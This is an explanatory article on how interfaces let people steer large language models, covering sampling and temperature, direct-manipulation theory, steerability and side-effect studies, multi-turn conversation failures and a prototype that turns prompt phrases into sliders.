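# Good Interfaces for Steering Large Language Models: Legibility, Control and Feedback

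## What does it mean to steer a language model through an interface?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants and agents, which take a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Most people use these models through an interface, which includes everything that lets a person instruct a model, see what it does and correct it. Text boxes, settings panels, logs of the commands an agent has run, stop buttons and thumbs-down icons are all parts of an interface. Steering means using these parts to bring the model's output closer to a goal.

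Most of what designers know about interfaces comes from programs that perform one fixed operation for each command. Users of a language model instead describe the result they want and leave the steps to it. This changes where users get stuck, partly because of how a model produces text.

### From a context to the next word

The text a model works on is called its context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the capital of France. Before the question reaches the network, the software silently adds a system prompt in front of it. This prompt contains the developer's instructions, in this case to be helpful and to answer concisely and correctly. System prompts can be long and detailed. The one for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had 1,700 words and covered even the length of bullet points. In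 a longer conversation, the context also includes the earlier messages.

From the context the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here u is a token's score and τ is a setting called temperature, which leaves the scores unchanged when it is 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the computation for the next token. It could always take the most likely token, but that tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Lowering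 the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are nearly equally likely.

Prompting changes the context but not the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A correction typed into a chat therefore lasts only as long as it stays in the context. The context has no separate place for tone, length or facts. All of it affects the probabilities for each new token, so a request for a friendlier email can also change sentences that the user was happy with.

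### Where a person can act

Suppose a user asks for an email telling a client that a delivery will be two weeks late, and finds the draft too stiff. The obvious next step is to ask the model to "make it warmer", but the user could also paste in two old emails as examples. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples in a prompt seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format, and that even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

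Settings are another way to steer a model, though developers usually see more of them than users do. Temperature changes how predictable the words are, so it would be a poor control for making the tone warmer. The available settings also change between versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings, and the service now rejects requests in which the developer has written the opening of the model's answer. Developers can choose among five effort levels, which govern how deeply the model reasons before it replies. A phrase that steers one version may also have little effect on the next. The previous version usually followed an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests of the new version, such an instruction did not stop the reasoning at medium effort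 or above, and the company advises developers to delete it and lower the effort level.

Users can also steer a model by changing its internals, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. In *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), Linus Lee, who prototypes software for reading and writing, describes trying this. He took a sentence about how differently synthesizers and acoustic instruments produce music, strengthened an internal feature for discussions of parenthood, and got a sentence about parents producing music differently from their children. He imagines sliders for qualities such as tone and style, with a preview that would show alternative sentences before the user picks one. The parenthood example shows both the possibility and the difficulty of this approach. The edit kept the sentence's structure but changed what it was about, which would be unacceptable in an email to a client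 about delivery dates.

On longer jobs, a person can steer the model by changing its plan. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that describes which libraries and coding style it will use before it writes a small to-do-list app. For the email, the plan might be to apologise, give the new date and offer a phone call, and the user might remove the call. A person can also decide which tools the model may use, such as whether it may look up the date in a calendar or send the email itself. This choice matters most once the model works as an agent.

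The slowest route is through later training. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then on preference data. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same context, with one marked as better, usually by a person. A user's rating of the email could become part of this data if the developer chooses to use it. The rating would then affect other people's emails some months later, but it would not change the draft on the screen.

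### Two gulfs and a steering wheel

A long list of places to intervene is little help to a user who can't tell which of them will make an email warmer. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes this problem with two terms that designers still use. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the actions the interface offers to get it. The gulf of evaluation is the effort needed to work out what the system did and whether it matches the user's goal.

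Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank whose operator wants to control how fast the water rises. A gauge that shows only the current level provides enough information to work out the rate, but the operator has to read it repeatedly and do the calculation mentally. A display that shows the rate itself removes that work.

Practice can hide a gulf. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" while his fingers type "dw", and asks how anything could be more direct. They reply that the gulf is as wide as before, but he has learned to cross it. The same presumably goes for people who are good at writing prompts, so their fluency is weak evidence that a text box suits everyone else.

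The paper also contrasts two ways of building an interface. In one, the user holds a conversation with an intermediary about things that are out of sight. In the other, the screen is a small world of objects, and the user acts on them and watches them change. Interfaces of this second kind are what the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called direct manipulation. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), gave four principles:

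- The object of interest stays visible.
- Physical actions or labelled buttons replace complex syntax.
- Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows immediately.
- Newcomers can start with a few commands and learn more in layers.

In Shneiderman's favourite example, a driver turns the wheel, sees the road swing round, and adjusts. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, and then a second command to find out where the car now was. He thought the office software of his day worked much like this. A chat box does too, because a user who types "warmer" has to wait and then reread the whole email to see what changed.

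The evidence for direct manipulation was mixed from the start. Shneiderman cited a finding that people took half as long with full-screen text editors as with editors that showed one line at a time. He also cited studies in which people who received a detailed flowchart of a program understood, debugged and modified it no better than people who had only the code. Hutchins and colleagues added that pointing and dragging work badly for repetitive jobs, for high precision and for referring to a whole class of things at once, and that "there is great power in descriptions". The last point matters more now than in 1985, because a language model can act on an ordinary description such as "apologise without admitting liability", which no toolbar has a button for.

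### Legibility, control and feedback

Legibility, the first of three properties, follows from the gulf of evaluation. It is how well a person can follow a model's output or actions and spot the errors in them. When the warmer email appears as a new block of text, the user has to compare it with the old one from memory, much like the operator with the level gauge. If the interface marks the changed words, the user can immediately see that "14 March" became "mid-March".

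Control addresses the gulf of execution. It is the user's power to set, adjust, interrupt or reverse what a model does, with predictable effect. Predictability matters most for language models. A tone slider that merely adds "be 20% warmer" to a hidden prompt can be unpredictable, even if it has an undo button and appears to meet Shneiderman's principles: one notch may do nothing, the next may add three exclamation marks, and either may change a date in the text. Researchers can measure how well control works as steerability, which is how close a user with a goal can bring a model to the best output it is able to produce.

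Feedback is information that comes back after an action. The system gives the user feedback by marking changes, showing a progress indicator, or confirming that an email was sent. Hutchins and colleagues stress the speed of this feedback, because rapid feedback lets people correct an action while they are still performing it. Users also give feedback to the system and its developer. If the user types "still too formal", the words enter the context and affect the next draft. A thumbs-down may go only to the developer and leave the email unchanged. A user who doesn't know where the feedback went cannot tell whether the model failed to improve or never received the complaint.

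Legibility and system-to-user feedback overlap, but either can exist without the other. For example, an agent's log that scrolls past at forty lines a second provides a lot of feedback, but hardly anyone can read it.

### Lee's question

In *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), Lee asked what properties good human-AI interfaces should have. He wrote it that May, half a year before ChatGPT, with the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 in mind. He thought capabilities were growing fast while the means of guiding them were "worryingly stagnant". He complained that prompts cannot be varied smoothly. To make a prompt slightly more specific, or to remove a fixation on one topic, a user has to rewrite it, which takes skill.

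Lee regards this as a safety problem as well as a nuisance. He points to Gopher, a Google language model whose developers opened its conversations with an 800-token prompt, most of it about telling the truth, being respectful and avoiding bias. The developers were stating their values through the same coarse channel that people use for ordinary requests, such as asking for a poem. Lee concludes that interface design is part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend without harmful side effects. With only coarse interfaces, people will find it harder to keep more complex models in line with their goals.

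The argument is plausible, but the Gopher prompt shows only that developers used a blunt tool for an important job. Lee does not test whether a finer tool would have done it better. Developers can also improve the model and leave the text box alone. Terry and colleagues observe that early language models were poor at following instructions and that training on instructions was among the more effective remedies, though they add that people still often struggle to get what they want in plain language. *Chat is the least interesting interface to LLMs* (2026) still makes much of the same complaint, on the grounds that prose is ambiguous and that users tend to prefer buttons and sliders to writing, and graphs and tables to reading.

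Lee takes the computer file as a model for something better. People can drag a file, delete it and fetch it back from the trash without knowing how the disk stores it. He wants a similar handle for ideas, with three properties. People should be able to manipulate it directly, for instance by picking up a sentence and combining it with another. Useful information, such as whether two ideas agree, should be visible at a glance. And it should carry its provenance, the record of where it came from. In the late-delivery email, the words "two weeks" would lead back to the warehouse's message. Lee admits that these properties are vague and that this bothers him.

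Two years later, in *What makes a good human interface?* (2024), he cut the list to two requirements. A good interface lets people see information clearly from the right perspectives and express their intent as naturally and precisely as they wish. He now treats direct manipulation only as a means, valuable because it makes it easy to try things out. He limits the claim to "engaged" interfaces, which people use to explore a subject or a creative medium, and excludes tools for finishing a well-defined task. Much everyday use of language models, including the email, is arguably the kind of task he excludes.

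### Agreeing on the task, the method and the result

Terry and colleagues start from the task and distinguish three kinds of alignment between user and model, which they illustrate with the request "Write a TODO app". Specification alignment is agreement on what to produce. The request leaves nearly everything open, so the assistant might first reply that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items. Process alignment is agreement on how to produce it, including which libraries to use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user judge the result, for example by running the app in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They distinguish verifying that an output meets the goal from understanding the output, which is much harder.

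Users don't always need to confirm what a model will do before it starts. If a wrong attempt would do little harm, it is often quickest to let the model try and then fix the result. Terry and colleagues want confirmation beforehand when actions are expensive, unsafe or irreversible. By this standard, a model could draft an email without confirmation but would need it before sending the email.

Agreement on the process can even come after the model has produced its output. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues in which the model writes code, the tool converts the code into plain-language steps, and the user edits the steps so that the model can write the code again. Participants in Liu's study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code. The user edits only a simplified version of the real process, but that seems to be enough for many purposes.

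Each kind of alignment has a corresponding gulf. The specification gulf is close to Norman's gulf of execution, and the validation gulf to his gulf of evaluation. The process gulf spans both, since people may want to change how a model works and also to check its answer by seeing how it got there. Norman thought good design could bridge his gulfs, but Terry and colleagues suspect that nobody will fully bridge any of these three for sufficiently advanced systems, because a very general model cannot convey everything it can do, even experts cannot understand its inner workings, and users may be unable to judge its output. They support the scheme with case studies of existing products and prototypes, which show that the categories fit, but they do not test whether designers who use it build better interfaces.

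There is no standard list of properties. Shneiderman lists four, Lee lists three and later two, and Terry and colleagues list three others. Hutchins and colleagues warned in 1985 that a checklist of surface features would probably miss what makes an interface work. The lists overlap a good deal. Lee's "seeing" and "provenance" come under legibility and his "expressing" under control, while Terry and colleagues' "process alignment" involves both. The clearest difference is over feedback such as a thumbs-down, which sends information from the user back to the developer. Lee's two verbs don't cover it, and Terry and colleagues deliberately consider only what a user can adjust during use, not how the model itself changes afterwards.

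## Why is it hard to get the output you want by typing a prompt?

A text box accepts any request in any words, so nobody has to learn commands or search through menus. This narrows Norman's gulf of execution considerably, but the box doesn't show users what to write. Someone who types "write a toast for Taylor" will probably get a bland toast, and may not be able to tell whether the problem is the model, the request or their own idea of a good toast.

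### Picturing the result in advance

The toast example comes from Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*. They start from Norman's account of how people use machines, in which a person sets a goal, forms an intention, chooses and carries out actions, and then judges the outcome. Designers have mostly ignored the intention. A word processor makes text bold in the same way whatever the user's reason for clicking the button. With a language model, the user types the intention, so a vague intention leads to a vague result. The "gulf of envisioning" is Subramonyam and colleagues' term for the distance between a person's first idea and a prompt that gets a good result. They divide it into three gaps.

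The capability gap concerns what the model can do and how to set up a task so that the model does it well. Suppose a user wants to cut a two-page text to one page. A human editor would make many small choices about what to keep, most of them while working. A user who hands over the job has to foresee those choices or leave them to the model. People find it hard to foresee such choices even for familiar tasks. Someone who writes instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one will probably leave out a step.

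The instruction gap is the difficulty of knowing how to word a prompt to get the intended output. The user may know that the toast should be lively, but has to choose between "make it funny", "make it punchy" and "act as a best friend". Subramonyam and colleagues argue that small changes in wording can lead to very different outputs, and users can't easily predict which changes will matter.

A perfectly worded request doesn't close the intentionality gap, which is the user's lack of a clear idea of what a good result would look like. Someone who writes a toast by hand decides along the way how long it should be and whether to mention Taylor's golf. Someone who types one line and receives a finished toast has skipped those decisions, and so has little to judge it against. This differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation because the user can read the whole toast and still not know what a good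 one would look like. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such users to rely too heavily on whatever the model produces.

Refining a prompt by trial and error takes time because the user has to read each result. Psychologists have also found that people tend to fixate on the first solution they see. A user who asks for a toast and gets a draft with a golf joke may spend four rounds improving the joke without considering a toast that has none.

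Subramonyam and colleagues support these claims with research on writing and problem-solving and an analysis of existing interfaces, but they don't measure how much each gap hinders users. The closest evidence they cite is an old study of artists drawing still lifes. Experts judged the work more original when the artists had spent more effort handling and rearranging the objects. This suggests that it helps to explore a problem before settling on a solution, though the artists made the drawings themselves instead of prompting a model.

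### Two reasons for a disappointing result

A bland toast could mean that the model can't write a better one, or that it can but the user didn't manage to get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two with a formula:

r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

Here r is a score for how well an output meets a particular user's goal. The highest score among all conceivable outputs is r\*(X), the highest among those the model can produce is r\*(S), and the score of the output the user actually gets is r(h). The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

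Suppose the best conceivable toast would score 10, the best one the model can produce would score 9, and the user ends up with a 5. The producibility gap is 1 point and the steerability gap is 4. Making the model capable of better toasts would gain this user at most one point unless it also became easier to steer. But most benchmarks for image generators measure only the quality of the images a model can produce, not whether users can get the image they want.

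A small steerability gap isn't enough either. If a model could write only one toast, scoring 3 points, its steerability gap would be zero and its producibility gap would be 7. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this trade-off. Image generators start from random noise set by a number called the seed. When they restricted one model to a single seed, people could steer it more accurately, but it became worse at matching images from other models.

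### Reproducing what the model has already made

Measuring the steerability gap directly requires knowing both what a user wants and the best output the model could produce for that goal. Vafa and colleagues instead give the user a goal. They show the user an output from the model and ask them to get the same model to produce it again. Because the model has already produced the target, the producibility gap is zero, and any distance between the target and the user's result is the steerability gap.

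In one study, 277 participants tried to reproduce 554 goal images by writing prompts for ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Each participant saw a goal image and had five attempts at a prompt, seeing the result after each one. Other people rated how close the results came to the goal images. They found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%.

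Practice within the five attempts helped only a little. In 62% of cases, the fifth image was closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Across models, the figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

Some of this improvement may have come from having several tries. To check, the researchers showed GPT-4o, a language model, each participant's first prompt but not the goal image or the result, and asked it to write variations. They compared the best image from these blind rewrites with the best image from the participant's own attempts, using an automatic measure of similarity. Blind rewriting achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20. The participants did learn something from looking at their results, but about half of their progress could have come from trying different words at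 random.

Users' descriptions were only part of the problem, because the model often failed to follow them. For 54% of first attempts, raters thought the prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it. By the fifth attempt, this had risen to 62%.

Chance also inflates the gap. With a new seed, even the caption that originally produced the goal image would usually give a different picture. Vafa and colleagues let another group choose their own seeds and found no significant improvement, but one of the models has more than four billion possible seeds, so nobody was likely to find the right one. People came closer when the researchers fixed the seed, so at least part of the 60% must come from randomness that no wording could have removed.

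In a smaller experiment with language models, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. Participants saw the original headline and the rewrite, and had five attempts to get the model to produce that rewrite from the original. Across 118 headlines, raters were very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time. They judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first attempt in about half of the cases, no better than chance.

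For ordinary writing, the 17% is probably too pessimistic. The models date from 2024, and the rules barred participants from using any word that appeared only in the goal headline, since otherwise they could have told the model to repeat it. In ordinary use, people who know they want the words "two weeks" in an email type them. The target was also unusually narrow, because a person who wants a witty headline would normally be happy with any of several. The test is more useful for comparing different ways of steering the same model.

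Vafa and colleagues made one such comparison with 500 participants and an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. One group rewrote their prompts as before. Another typed a first prompt and then, in each round, chose between the current image and two variations of it. A learning algorithm trained on a simulated user had set how different the variations should be. The last image was closer to the target than the first 55% of the time with typed prompts and 74% of the time with suggested images. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe, the average gain was about two and a half times as large. Both groups used the same model, so the improvement came from the way people steered it. Apparently they could recognise a closer picture even when they couldn't describe the difference.

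### Changing one thing and getting another

A single score for how closely a text matches the user's request hides unwanted changes, such as a "warmer" email that has also become vaguer about the delivery date. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures these side effects separately. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The steering error is the distance between the text the user asked for and the text the model returned. Its two components are miscalibration, which means changing the requested quality too much or too little, and side effects, which are changes in other qualities.

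For example, a user might have a text that scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and ask for a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. If the model returns a text that scores 0.6 for both, the difficulty is 0.1 too low and the formality is 0.3 too high, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Chang and colleagues measure miscalibration by dividing the shortfall by the change the user requested, which gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. They measure side effects by dividing the unwanted change by the total distance the text moved, which gives 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

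They found something close to this when they gave language models 2,048 rewriting requests, made from 64 texts with 32 goals each. The median side-effect score for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best models in the test, was 0.72. Larger and newer models generally came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects hardly shrank. When asked to make a text harder to read, the models also tended to make it more formal. They made larger errors when asked to make it harder to read and *less* formal, a combination that is possible but presumably rare in their training data.

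Chang and colleagues tried prompts with detailed instructions, a request to explain each edit and a warning to change nothing else, but large side effects remained. Generating several answers and keeping the best one worked better. The best of four answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single answer from the much stronger GPT-4.1. In Vafa's terms, the small model could produce the better text but seldom did when prompted once. However, this method takes a lot of compute and needs a numerical measure of what the user wants to pick the best answer.

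In a simpler version of the experiment with only difficulty and formality, training also cut the small model's average error from 0.30 to 0.12. Training didn't reduce side effects on the ordinary requests, partly because the untrained model had copied the text unchanged 13% of the time, and an unchanged text has no side effects. All the models are from 2023 to 2025, and word-counting formulas are a crude way to measure formality. Still, the experiment shows why a user can clearly ask for exactly one change and not get what they asked for.

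In programming, such damage can build up over a conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 542 tasks over eight rounds of new requirements. Behaviour that had worked earlier broke in 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model. Requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs were especially likely to break something, and later rounds rarely repaired the damage.

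### When the request arrives in pieces

People who haven't fully worked out what they want tend to explain it bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models were much less accurate when given instructions this way, although conversation seems well suited to it. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces and had another language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

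In one of their examples, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. Separate messages then give the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate, which is last in the researchers' list. If the model answers before it receives the melting rate, its answer will probably be three hours, which it then has to abandon.

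Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% with complete instructions to 65% with instructions split across messages. The paper's headline figure, a 39% drop, averages the relative losses over all models and tasks. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

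The models could still solve most of the tasks on a good run. Laban and colleagues repeated every conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, which they call aptitude, with the 10th. Aptitude fell by 16%, while the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two people who gave the same information in the same order could therefore get very different results. The gap was still about 30 points with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model nearly deterministic.

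The researchers traced the failures to models that proposed complete solutions too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then built on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Further tests on four of the tasks support this explanation:

| How the instruction reached the model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
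| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |

In the second and fourth rows, the model receives a full list of the pieces before its final answer. GPT-4o gets 91% right when the list opens a new conversation and 77% when it comes at the end of an old one, so the earlier exchange seems to lower accuracy. This supports the researchers' advice for when a conversation goes wrong. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that they recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far, then starting a new chat with the summary. An interface could provide a single button that does both.

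### Have newer models fixed this?

Newer models have improved, but the problem was still large in early 2026, when Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder, the average drop in performance shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall for GPT-5.2, from over 90% to 48.5%. The test used four of the original six tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a jumbled sequence can't explain the result. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) describes a third test, which used factual questions and paired each of ten models with seven document-search systems. On average, accuracy fell by 11.7% when the system searched with all of the user's messages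 and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. The second drop is larger because a message such as "that person also directed a film" makes a poor search query on its own.

All of these users were simulated. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because real people change their minds and may never supply every detail. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, which a real person often would. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions from real patients, and GPT-5's average score also fell there, from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next turn. But a follow-up question may be harder than the first, and unlike the simulations, the benchmark doesn't pair each conversation with a single complete question.

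Researchers also disagree about the cause. Laban and colleagues blame unreliable models and want developers to fix them. Liu and colleagues consider early guessing a sensible response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between how a user expresses a wish and how the model interprets it. For example, a user who is unhappy with an answer may send the next part of the request, and the model may take this as approval. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close this gap alone, because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

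Their own remedy, a second model called the mediator, counts against that last claim. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, following rules drawn from a few earlier failures, such as treating a solution as unsatisfactory unless the user has explicitly approved it. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rises from 48.5% to 72.6%. It could hardly have risen so much if the information had been missing from the conversation. By the end of these conversations, the user has said everything the model needs, but the model has trouble putting it together. The mediator is still useful for interface design. If users could read and edit the rewritten request before the model acted on it, the mediator would provide what Terry and colleagues call specification alignment.

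Training can help as well. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer while the user was still supplying details. Its accuracy on instructions split across messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. A variant trained on examples the model wrote itself reached 70.1%.

### The case for plain language

Typing a prompt still works very well for people who know what they want and can say it in one message. The text box's great strength is flexibility, the power of descriptions that Hutchins and colleagues noted in 1985. In Laban's experiment, GPT-4.1 solved more than 90% of the programming, database, software-command and maths problems through the same text box when it received complete instructions.

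People can start writing prompts without training, but they may need it to get good results. Vafa's participants came from a general survey platform and could start typing immediately, which few people could do with a database language, but they had difficulty getting the output they wanted. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, in which people without AI expertise struggled to make systematic progress when designing chatbot prompts.

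Better evidence suggests that exact wording matters less than it used to. In Laban's tests, models kept 95% of their performance when the instruction was rewritten as a list of loosely phrased pieces in one message, though the weaker models kept only 86 to 92%. The instruction gap therefore seems smaller than Subramonyam and colleagues suggested in 2024, at least for tasks with a checkable answer. The other two gaps remain largely unchanged, because a model that can handle every phrasing of "write a toast" still lacks the detail about golf if the user leaves it out.

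Subramonyam and colleagues propose a "prompt prompter", a tool that would identify what a given kind of task requires and prompt the user for any missing details, such as who the audience is. Such questions could also help users with the intentionality gap, because they have to decide on an answer.

This remains largely untested with real people. In Laban's simulations, the models often asked about missing details, and the simulated user could reply with the relevant piece, but the models still guessed too early. The gains in *Found in Conversation* come from waiting, which is easier than choosing a good question, and they depend on a user who keeps volunteering information. The simulated users also had the complete request from the start, so these experiments don't show how questions help people who have not yet made up their minds, who may benefit from them most.

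Liu and colleagues argue that users generally expect a provisional answer at once and dislike repeated requests for clarification, though they offer no data on how many questions people will tolerate. Terry and colleagues' rule for confirmation probably applies to clarifying questions too, so a model asked for a toast can start with a quick draft.

To ask only when necessary, a model has to recognise when information is missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests this with a benchmark that labels each point in a conversation as answerable or still underspecified. The labels were hard to get right. Eight human annotators found that the first version systematically counted some details as essential when they only confirmed what a reader would have assumed anyway.

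## Do sliders, menus and other controls steer better than words alone?

Some preferences are hard to type because they are matters of degree. In a recent experiment, a woman wanted a text at half its length, and the chatbot cut it to a fifth. She complained that she could only add more adverbs and try to move it back. A slider could help because it has positions between "half" and "a fifth". Its effect depends on what it is connected to, and designers have connected sliders to several quite different things inside and around a language model.

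### Turning a phrase into a slider

In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment with Malleable Prompting, a prototype that turns phrases in a prompt into widgets. Suppose a user types "Write a friendly announcement for team members in three paragraphs, with a table". A language model picks out the phrases that express preferences and proposes a widget for each: a slider for "friendly", a dropdown for "team members", a counter for "three paragraphs" and an on/off switch for the table. The user can also select any other phrase and attach a widget to it.

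The dropdown and the counter simply swap words in the prompt. The slider changes the probabilities from which the software draws each token. Before each token, the network computes these probabilities both with the word "friendly" in the prompt and without it. The difference between the two logarithms is the word's influence on that token, and the slider multiplies this influence by a number, λ:

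log p_λ(token) = log p_without(token) + λ × [log p_with(token) − log p_without(token)]

The software then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the word "friendly" has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has the effect it would have in an ordinary prompt. Higher values exaggerate that effect. The slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5.

Suppose the announcement can open only with "Hey" or "Dear". The word "friendly" triples the probability of "Hey", from 10% to 30%, and lowers that of "Dear" from 90% to 70%. At λ = 2 the software applies each change twice, which gives 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for "Hey" and 0.9 × (0.7/0.9)², or about 0.54, for "Dear". After rescaling, "Hey" has a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.54), or about 62%. At λ = 3 the same calculation gives about 86%.

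The method also lets the interface show which words a slider influenced. The software divides a word's probability under the current settings by its probability with that one slider at zero. At λ = 2, "Hey" has a ratio of 0.62/0.10, or about 6, so the interface marks it green when the user clicks on "friendly". If the software drew "Dear" instead, the ratio would be about 0.4 and the interface would mark it red. Words with ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 get no colour.

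Zhang and colleagues tested whether the colours predict what happens when the user moves the slider again. The probability of coloured words changed in the predicted direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for uncoloured words. Green marks were right 85% of the time but red marks only 58%, so users should probably ignore the red ones.

This method takes extra computation. A prompt with three sliders needs five passes through the network for each token, although the software can run them in parallel. The method also needs access to the token probabilities, so the researchers ran it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

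### How far the text follows the slider

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the simplest alternative, which is to type an instruction such as "formality: 2/7" at the top of the prompt. Using 100 real writing prompts and 35 qualities, they generated texts at seven settings and had another language model rate from 1 to 7 how strongly each quality came through. With a perfect control, each step up would raise the rating by one point. Typed numbers raised it by 0.32 points per step on average, or about two points from the lowest setting to the highest. The new method raised it by 0.61 points per step, or nearly four points in total.

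However, the test covered a much wider range than the slider does. Its seven settings ran from λ = −10 to 10, about 3.3 apart, so the slider's range of 0 to 3 fits inside a single step. The negative settings suppressed a quality, which the slider can't do. The effect levelled off above about 3.3, so the researchers capped the slider at 3. The two-word example suggests why the effect would level off, since the probability of "Hey" is already above 99.99% at λ = 10. The slope of 0.61 shows that the method can adjust a quality over a wide range, but it is weak evidence that the slider's half steps feel even to a user.

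Typed numbers still worked better than the new method for five of the 35 qualities, including friendliness (a slope of 0.34, against 0.10 for the new method) and warmth (0.40 against 0.25). Someone who wants a warmer email may therefore get better results by typing a number.

Sliders can also interfere with one another. The software works out each phrase's influence separately and then adds them together. In a second analysis with a different model as judge, the slope was 0.74 when one quality varied, 0.71 with two and 0.43 with three. Each slider therefore has much less effect when a user has three than when they have one. Typed numbers also lost accuracy, falling from 0.45 to 0.26, so the new method was still more accurate.

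Sliders can also have side effects on content. Zhang and colleagues write that higher settings preserve the underlying content, but one of their own examples shows some drift. Without the instruction to be playful, the model's explanation of language models ends with a warning that their output may be wrong or biased and needs checking. At λ = 1, the warning is gone, and because this setting is the same as ordinary prompting, typing "playful" would have removed it too. Raising the slider to λ = 3 made the drift worse, as the text falsely describes a model trained on "every conversation, book, movie, and meme ever made".

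### What twelve users achieved

In the user study, 12 people tried to reproduce target texts, once with Malleable Prompting and once with an ordinary chat window running the same model. One task was to write an email about a schedule change, first for a colleague, then for a manager, then for a client. The other was to explain language models to three audiences. Each target had four preferences to meet, such as a formal tone or bullet points. Participants met an average of 3.61 of the four with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat.

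Each condition produced 36 texts, which met about 130 of 144 preferences with the prototype and 119 with the chat window. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it would have disappeared if a dozen judgements had gone the other way. The study also can't show which part of the prototype helped, because the chat window lacked several of its features: sliders, highlights, a button that suggested preferences to add, and a diagram of earlier versions that users could return to.

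The participants were mostly in their twenties, used language models for writing every day and were recruited through the researchers' social networks. They rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the prototype and 4.08 with chat, but they presumably knew which tool the researchers had built.

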